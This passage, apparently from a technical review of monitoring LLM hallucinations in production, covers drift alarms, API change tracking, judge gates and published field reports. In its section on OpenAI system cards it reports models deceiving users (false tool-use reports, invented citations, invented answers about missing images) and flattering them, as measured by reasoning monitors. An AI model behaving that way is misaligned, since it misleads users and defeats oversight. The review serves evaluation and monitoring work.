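| 8 | 7.7% | 1.54 | 4.18 |

No single day is even two standard errors above normal, but the total passes 4 on day 8.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. For 1,000 scored responses a day and $k=0.5$, standard approximations give:

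| Threshold $h$ | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 7 days |
| 4 | 11 months | 9 days |
| 5 | 2.5 years | 11 days |

Four more days of delay make false alarms about eight times rarer, which is a favourable trade-off. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives the general rule that the delay is roughly the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the information each observation adds. That information falls with the square of the shift's size, so the shop would need about four times as much data to detect a rise to 2.5%.

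These delays are optimistic because they assume that only chance moves the flag rate from day to day, when it also varies with weekdays, promotions and delivery problems. The shop would have to estimate this normal variation from its own records, and the more variation there is, the longer detection would take. The alarm also can't distinguish this rise from judge drift, since a one-point drop in the judge's specificity would raise the flag rate slightly more (0.98 points).

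Alarm settings may not carry over from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed CUSUM rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on a different measure detected 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift.

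Itkin applies CUSUM within a single response to detect the first hallucinated word. The best versions caught fewer than a third of hallucinations, and raised the alarm 11 to 13 tokens after those began. The threshold allowed one false alarm per 100 sound tokens on average. Itkin puts a typical response at about 120 tokens, so most sound responses would probably get a false alarm.

### Alarms on surface signals and true error

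A CUSUM alarm on a surface signal is useful only if the signal changes when the model's error changes. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) tests this on a small model that estimates how much of a satellite image shows water, clouds, ice and three other classes. The model answered six differently worded prompts for each image, and the monitor tracked how much the answers disagreed. The monitor had no access to the correct answers, which Mousist used afterwards to measure the true error.

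Mousist set $k=0.25$ and used simulations on clean images to choose a threshold of about 14.54, aiming for a 5% chance of any false alarm. It then steadily degraded the test images, with stripes in one experiment and blur in the other. The two experiments produced eight alarms across the six classes. In seven of these cases, the final error was higher than on clean images. The exception was ice and snow under blur, where the error fell from 2.68 to 2.45 percentage points. With stripes, the error for clouds rose from 12.8 to 15.0 points without an alarm.

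This moderately supports using surface signals, but the test was small. Its 135 image patches overlapped and came from only 15 scenes. Like repeated sampling, disagreement misses self-consistent errors.

### Tracking models behind an interface

Many businesses use a language model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts to another company's servers. The provider can change the model without telling them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (each a single model offered by a single provider) for more than four months to find out how often this happens.

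The method sends the letter "x" as a prompt and requests one token of output, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the server processes each request in a batch with others. The method therefore averages them over several requests. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in two periods, and $n$ is the number of different tokens returned, the difference between the periods is:

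$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

A permutation test checks whether $D$ is larger than chance would produce. It pools the responses, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference larger than $D$.

Chauvin and colleagues first tested the method on 58 altered variants of each of five open models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made the variants by training the models slightly further, removing some of their weights or adding noise to the weights. The table compares the method with two alternatives. AUROC here is the chance that a comparison of the original with an altered model gives a larger difference than a comparison of the original with itself.

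| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token responses | 0.67 | $146 |

The method could detect a single step of further training. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of training that changes the model much less.

Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt every hour to live endpoints from ten providers and collected more than 1.7 million responses. They had no record of real changes, so they used a very strict rule. They compared neighbouring windows of 24 responses and counted a change only if $D$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights,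 which users might expect to stay the same. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had none. The strict rule probably missed small changes, so the live results are less sensitive than the controlled tests.

Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed a specific change. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

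Two later studies obtained confirmation of changes they had detected. In one of them, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change to the model can change which one is more likely. This method doesn't need token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints in the earlier study's survey returned. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One change matched a public notice by the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

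In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent 800 short requests at each check and compared the embeddings of the answers with those from a baseline. In controlled tests, they detected changes in model family, model version, inference software or numerical precision at the next check. A change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. An alarm on a live endpoint led the provider, Parasail, to confirm that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

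None of these studies measured whether answers became less true. The redirected Mistral requests may have received better answers from the larger model. On one endpoint in the 189-endpoint study, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider's software converted tokens to text. Such an alarm is a reason to retest the chatbot, but it is not evidence that the chatbot hallucinates more.

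Fixed prompts have one advantage over statistics on live traffic. Because the prompt is always the same, a change in customers' questions during a January sale can't cause an alarm. But using a fixed prompt such as the letter "x" also means testing only the model, so the result would not change if the shop's software stopped retrieving the refund policy.

### Which signal reveals which failure

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) puts a provider's silent model update and an outdated document index into different classes of failure because they need different repairs, even if customers see the same wrong answer. The two failures also differ in which signals can reveal them. The table applies the shop's detector to these two cases and four others, assuming that the detector scores every response.

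| Case | Surface signals | Daily flag rate | Verdicts on single responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated error | No visible effect | At most one extra flag | 80% chance of a flag |
| Constant high error rate | No change to detect | No change to detect, though a corrected rate can reveal the level | Flags on about 80% of the errors |
| Silent model update | Often a shift, especially on fixed prompts | A shift only if the update affects errors or false alarms | Flags on new errors, but no cause |
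| Stale document index | Usually no shift | No shift if the detector uses the same documents | Errors missed, unless the detector has newer evidence |
| Errors moving between topics | Possibly no shift | No overall shift, but shifts within topics | Flags on errors in any topic |
| Changed judge | No shift | A shift although the chatbot is the same | Accuracy changes without warning |

Aggregate drift signals don't reveal an isolated error, because the daily number of flags normally varies by about 25. They also don't reveal a constant error rate, which is a more serious problem because it can mislead many customers every day.

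#### Errors that move between topics

Suppose 1,000 of the daily questions are about sale items and 9,000 are about everything else, with 2% of the answers hallucinated in each group. After a model update, hallucinations on sale items rise from 20 to 110 a day, while hallucinations on other topics fall from 180 to 90. The total stays at 200 and the overall flag rate stays at 6.5%. But the flag rate for sale questions doubles from 6.5% to about 13%, a jump of more than eight standard errors in one day.

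Tracking each topic separately would catch this, but each extra topic adds false alarms. A limit of three standard errors gives a false alarm about once every two years for a single series, but about once every five weeks for 20 independent topics.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found a similar pattern in a small manual test of Claude models on 25 programming tasks. Results on database query and login tasks were mostly stable across models, while tasks that required strictly formatted output often failed in new ways. Because the errors were in code and formatting, the test supports the general practice of tracking categories separately, but not any specific finding about hallucinations.

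The average verdict can also stay level while the system changes in another respect. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents by Pandey (2026) in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. A surface signal would have revealed that drop.

#### Stale documents

An outdated index is the hardest case in the table because every signal, including faithfulness scores, can look normal. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) points out that these scores reveal little about how a system behaves as its documents change.

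A model given an outdated document is unlikely to correct it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated evidence could overturn answers that models otherwise got right, and that dating the evidence made little difference. But large models responded almost perfectly if the prompt stated when the evidence stopped applying.

Embeddings are not much help either. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. On average, changing a value in a statement shifted its embedding less than paraphrasing the statement did. An answer that says "30 days" when the rule is now 14 would therefore have almost the same embedding as a correct one.

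Uncertainty fails for a similar reason when the outdated fact is in the model itself. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model can state such a fact with low uncertainty, so methods that search for new evidence only when uncertainty is high leave the error in place. A probe trained to recognise outdated facts did better. When the system could look up evidence for 20% of the questions, the probe found between 54% and 84% of these errors, depending on the model. But the probe only covers what the model learned in training, so it would not detect an old document in the shop's index. The shop needs to check directly that the index contains the current policy.

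### Checking every response, watching aggregates, or both

The main argument for checking every response is that hallucinations harm individual customers. If the hallucination rate stays constant, the shop's detector could still stop most of the false answers, while a drift alarm would stop none. Verdicts also give staff the examples they need to find the cause. The drawbacks are false alarms and the cost of running the detector. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) note in *Entropy Sentinel* that the cost of LLM judges grows in proportion to traffic, so in practice operators judge only a small part of it.

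Detectors that are too weak to judge single responses can still help track the hallucination rate in aggregate. Suppose a detector has a specificity of 95% but catches only a quarter of hallucinations, so it would protect few customers. If the hallucination rate rises from 2% to 3%, the detector's flag rate rises by only 0.2 points, but at 10,000 responses a day that increase reaches three standard errors in about 12 days. This assumes that specificity stays constant, because a 0.2-point drop in specificity would raise the flag rate by almost as much.

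Memoli Buffa and Del Corro provide experimental support for this use of weak signals. They trained a small classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from the entropy of the model's token probabilities, then averaged its predictions over a set of questions to estimate the model's accuracy. They used two benchmarks for training and eight other science and mathematics benchmarks for testing. With the better of two pairs of training benchmarks, the average error was between 3 and 15 percentage points, depending on the model. The averages could be accurate even when the classifier was close to chance on single answers, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

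The results were less consistent on open-ended requests from real users, where the target was an LLM judge's score. For four of nine models, the estimates for 11 categories of request had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the judge's scores. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. The classifier also needs retraining whenever the operator changes the model's settings, because new settings can shift the entropy without affecting quality. This seriously limits its use for detecting silent updates, because the operator wouldn't know that retraining was necessary.

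Both approaches leave gaps that the other can partly fill, which is the case for combining them. If the shop's flag rate climbed to 7.5%, staff could compare several signals to narrow down the cause:

1. The mix of topics would show whether customers were asking more questions about sale items.
2. Fixed prompts would show whether the provider had changed the model.
3. A new run of the judge on responses with known labels would show whether the judge had changed.
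4. Human labels on a fresh sample would show whether hallucinations had really become more common.

Labelling takes the most work, and an alarm helps the shop decide when to do it. For example, if fixed prompts reveal a model update, staff can label more responses in the following days, even if the flag rate hasn't moved. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* notes that an operator may have to discard old calibration after such a change. A detector threshold that suited the old model could block too many or too few of the new model's answers.

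The argument for combining single-response detectors with drift alarms rests on calculations and on separate tests of each. No published study seems to have run both on the same live traffic, with human labels to show which failures each one found. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro come closest. They measured both individual and aggregate signals on the same answers, but they used benchmarks and compared sets of questions instead of periods of time. Evidence from live systems is scarce for monitoring in general. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, and only nine report one in live production.

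## Evidence from deployed systems

Few companies report how well their hallucination checks work with real customers. The public record includes a case study of a food-ordering agent, the safety documents that OpenAI releases with its models, descriptions of two detection services, and Anthropic's account of a quality problem that its own tests missed. In almost every case, the company that built the system also measured it.

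### A gate with no connection to its judge

Zhang and colleagues at Lumivate studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, changes the customer's cart and places the order once the customer confirms it. A program generated the test conversations from 34 types of scenario, such as large group orders, cancellations and dietary restrictions. Each conversation had five to nine customer messages.

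Two automatic checks ran on each conversation. An LLM judge passed or failed it on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note a suspected bug. A separate gate passed or failed the whole conversation, and only the gate's verdict could block anything. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one set, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another set of 220, the gate again passed every conversation, although the judge noted possible bugs in 125 of them.

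The second result is clearly a failure to act on the judge's output. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a fixed rule, and no code connected the gate to the judge's scores or notes. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had returned no response. Even a perfect judge would not have changed these results, so they are not evidence about the accuracy of LLM judges.

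The judge's rubric made its notes harder to use, even for staff who looked at them. Of the 125 notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because it was the closest category. People found 30 recurring problems across all the sets they reviewed. Half of these were in areas the rubric didn't cover, such as keeping track of the order or handling allergies.

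It is less clear how often the judge missed a defect. Zhang and colleagues think it usually detected them, but they did not match each of its notes with the defects that people had confirmed. Many of the notes may have been false alarms. Two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, which together made 16 different conversations (20%). The judge had written notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets are comparable, about two thirds of the notes were on conversations in which neither annotator found a defect.

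Some of those notes may still have been right, because the annotators overlooked defects too. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. But if the notes had fed directly into the gate, more than half of all conversations would have failed, which few businesses would accept.

The judge probably missed defects that depend on several messages. In one test, the customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then says "just confirm my order". To check the agent's response, the judge has to know what the agent offered three messages earlier. In another, a customer with a full cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm anyway. Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's chance of catching such cases as very low or almost nil, compared with "medium" for an invented statistic. They also give an invented price a low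 rating. It appears in a single reply, but checking it requires the contents of the cart. They suggest giving the judge the cart before and after each message and adding the missing categories to the rubric, but they have not tested either change.

The study covers one agent for one brand, and only some of the defects are hallucinations. The test scenarios were deliberately difficult, multi-message ones, so ordinary customers would probably encounter fewer of the defects that the judge handles worst. The counts are small, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. Even if the gate had been able to react to quality problems, missing all 23 would be compatible with a true sensitivity of up to 14%.

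Zhang and colleagues report that the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in a first batch. This headline figure is also hard to reconcile with their other results, because the conversation numbers place that batch among the 100 conversations that the gate passed. The two catches probably came from the judge's log. The finding about the missing connection is more secure because it comes from reading the code and from mechanical counts, neither of which relies on human labels.

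### OpenAI's factuality grader

OpenAI publishes a safety document called a system card with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an LLM grader with web access that extracts the claims in a response and looks for minor and major factual errors. OpenAI ran it on responses to prompts that were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. OpenAI's chart for the card gives these results:

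| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first two columns measure different things, because the claim rate includes minor errors and the response rate doesn't. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures imply an average of about 7.5 claims per response, of which about 0.34 were wrong. The share of its responses with any error is therefore between 4.8% and 34%. A company that wanted to block every response with an error would need the exact share to estimate how many responses it would block.

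To validate the grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. If the claims had the same mix of errors as the responses in the table, a rater who marked every claim correct would have agreed with the grader at least 87% of the time. So either the sample contained far more errors than usual, or people and the grader often disagreed about which claims were wrong.

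OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right when it flagged errors that people had not. Cecil and Freedman found something similar in medical answers, where experts confirmed most of the errors that only GPT-5 had flagged. But OpenAI does not report how many disagreements it inspected or the grader's sensitivity and specificity, so outsiders cannot correct the published rates.

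The comparison between models is more dependable than the rates. If the grader wrongly flagged 2% of correct claims and missed no false ones, the true error rates would be about 2.6% for gpt-5-thinking and 10.9% for o3, instead of 4.5% and 12.7%. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking would then be 77% lower than o3's, rather than 65% lower. The comparison could mislead if the grader made different mistakes on the two models' answers, as Fiedler's judge did on answers by Qwen and Gemma.

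#### The same model in a later card

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, again used prompts representative of production. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 on par with its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were wrong in each of five fields, including law and finance.

The news site Aigazine gives overall rates from this card. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had a major error, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for the older GPT-5 Thinking. In August, OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. If Aigazine's figures are right, that model's rate of incorrect claims fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, while the share of its responses with a major error rose by about half.

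A change in the grader or the prompts is a better explanation than a change in the model, which is unlikely to move the two rates so far in opposite directions. For example, a grader that split responses into more, smaller claims would lower the claim rate even if the answers were identical. Rates from different cards are therefore not comparable, even when the model and the description of the test are the same.

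OpenAI produced these figures by having each model answer representative prompts for the test, not by checking responses that customers received. The December card also reports how often deception occurred in live traffic. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This includes invented facts and citations and false reports about the use of tools, but not honest mistakes. Before release, some users received the new model in a trial, and automatic monitors that read the model's reasoning checked large samples of this traffic. They classed 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI gives no error rates for the monitors alongside these figures. If the monitors wrongly flagged just 1% of honest responses, more than half of the 1.6% would be false alarms.

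#### Prompts chosen for their difficulty

OpenAI moved its hallucination tests to harder material in 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) adds two sets: prompts that call for many facts, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) uses all three sets. For GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI went back to using only flagged conversations.

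| Model and month | Compared with | Result on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; 3% fewer responses with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | Significant improvement on all three sets |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates over 60% lower on medical, legal and financial prompts; about 30% lower on the other two sets |
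| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower on all three sets |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) each also include a section on flagged conversations.

OpenAI warns in several of these cards that the error rates do not reflect production, and the difference can be large. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 2,000 of the same 100,000 questions wrongly, an error rate of 2%, and that both models get 1,000 of those questions wrong. If users flag all of the old model's errors and OpenAI tests the new model on those 2,000 questions, it will get 1,000 wrong. Its error rate on the test is 50%, or 25 times its rate in production.

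The example also shows that such a test can favour the new model. If the old model repeats all its mistakes, its error rate is 100% and it looks twice as bad as the new one, although the two are equally accurate. The bias is smaller if the flagged conversations come from several older models, or if the old model gets some questions right on a second attempt. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the customer who was pleased to hear that the shop accepts sale items would not have flagged the answer.

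Difficult prompts are still worth using because errors in ordinary traffic have become rare. If a new model reduced the share of wrong claims by a quarter, from 0.8% to 0.6%, OpenAI would need to grade about 27,000 claims from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. On a difficult set where the share fell from 40% to 30%, about 350 claims from each would be enough. Difficult sets are therefore more useful for developing models, but less useful to a business that wants to know how many of its customers will get a wrong answer.

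For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also checked whether the model repeated the error that a user had flagged. This check is narrower than looking for any error in a response, but its results are probably more reliable because the grader has a specific error to look for.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses are only 3% less likely to contain an error. It attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. Taken literally, "23% more likely to be correct" implies that at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts were wrong. OpenAI may instead mean that errors became 23% rarer. In that case, a modest increase in the number of claims could cancel most of the gain per response. For example, if errors are independent, a response with ten claims and a 10% error rate per claim has a 65% chance of containing at least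 one error. With a 7.7% error rate and about 12.5 claims, the chance is 63%, which is 3% lower in relative terms. Users would then get more correct information per response but encounter an error almost as often as before.

The same card also describes a test closer to ordinary traffic. OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. The share of replies with fabricated facts appeared to rise with GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects that removing details caused false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. For instance, if the process deleted an order number from the customer's message, an order number in the reply could look fabricated to the grader. OpenAI also found that replayed conversations gave different rates from the original traffic for the same model. Estimating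 a production rate before launch is therefore hard even for a company with full access to its own logs.

### Two services for live responses

Microsoft and vLLM have each described a system that checks responses while an application is running. The two systems differ mainly in what happens after they find an error.

The Microsoft service described by Wang and colleagues repairs the response. A decision tree combines the results of its name-recognition, entailment and span checks, and a rewriting step then corrects the text. In the refund answer, it might replace "That includes sale items" with "Sale items are excluded" and leave the other sentences unchanged. This is better for the customer than a blocked reply if the flag was right. After a false alarm, rewriting can make a correct sentence wrong, so the new text needs its own check. Rewriting also slows the response, and the developers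 had to balance this delay against precision and cost. They tested the service on stored data and live traffic, making it one of the few detection systems evaluated in production.

HaluGate checks responses without changing them. A small classifier first picks out the questions that call for facts, so a request for a poem skips the remaining steps. The token-level detector and the entailment model then check the responses to those questions. HaluGate attaches the result to each response as metadata, and the operator's software can block the response, show a warning or do nothing. If the shop had no code to read this metadata, its system would have the same fault as the ordering agent's gate.

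The token-level detector is fast enough to check responses before delivery, but by vLLM's own estimate it misses nearly half of hallucinations when used alone. The speed and accuracy figures are the developers' own and don't come from a customer's live traffic. An operator would have to measure false alarms on its own responses before letting either system change or block them.

### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

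Anthropic (2025), in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, explains why some responses from its Claude models got worse in August and early September 2025. The causes were three faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
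- From 25 August, a wrong server setting made some very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions.
- A code change at about the same time exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most probable token from the model's choices.

Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and initial releases to small groups of users did not clearly reveal the problem. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still complete a benchmark task. User complaints drew attention to the faults, but the complaints were confusing because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when a routine change in how requests were distributed among servers made the first fault much more common,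 but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading problematic conversations unless users had reported them.

The first fault shows how an average can hide a problem. If a misdirected request scored ten points lower on some measure of quality, the average over all requests would have fallen by only 0.08 points in early August and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. The harm was spread unevenly, since about 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. At the initial rate of misdirected requests, one test prompt an hour, as in API tracking, would have reached a faulty server about once every five days.

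A simple per-response check for unexpected characters could have caught the most visible symptom, and Anthropic later added tests of this kind. It also decided to run more sensitive quality tests continuously on its production systems. The account concerns response quality in general, so it does not show how many of the bad responses contained hallucinations or whether a faithfulness detector would have flagged them.

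### Agreement and conflict with benchmarks

OpenAI's system cards include several tests of the same models, which allows some direct comparisons between ordinary traffic and benchmarks. In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking's share of wrong claims was 65% lower than o3's on prompts representative of production. On prompts from two public benchmarks for long answers, OpenAI found more than 80% fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions answered without web access, the share of wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%, a reduction of 13%. The new model did better on all three tests, but the long-answer benchmarks overstated the size of the improvement in production, and SimpleQA greatly understated it.

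Tests can also disagree about the direction of a change. The December card has the clearest example, in its figures for deception:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial prompts based on production | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Questions with a broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about a missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

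Deception became much rarer in live traffic, but invented answers about missing images became far more common. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts that allowed only a fixed format, such as a single whole number, so the model could not say that it had no image. With a looser format, the rate of invented answers still rose from 34.1% to 54%. Such prompts are presumably rare in ordinary use, but a company whose software always requires a fixed format could see the higher rate, so the live average would be misleading for that company.

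Comparisons for other kinds of behaviour are also mixed. In the GPT-5 card, flattery of users fell by similar amounts in tests with fixed prompts (64%) and in live trials (69% to 75%). In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in live trials.

These comparisons concern how often models make errors. The field reports provide little evidence about detector accuracy to compare with the benchmarks. OpenAI's 75% is an agreement rate on claims whose selection method is unknown, Zhang and colleagues have no matched labels for their judge, and vLLM's estimate does not come from live customers. Field reports and labelling studies clearly agree only that people overlook errors. OpenAI's raters missed errors that the grader found, and Zhang and colleagues' annotators each missed defects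 that the other caught.

Selective disclosure makes the reports harder to interpret. OpenAI decides which tests to publish and when to change them. It had a sound technical reason for moving to difficult prompts, but the change means that hallucination rates can't be compared across all the cards from August 2025 to September 2026. Companies that sell detectors choose which data to report results on, and a company whose detector did badly in production has little reason to publish anything.

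Incident reports are filtered in a similar way. Anthropic published its account after many users had complained, and users complain about errors they can see, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A model that misstated refund policies without obvious signs of error would draw fewer complaints, and its operator might never learn there was anything to report. The small number of published incidents is therefore poor evidence that such failures are rare.
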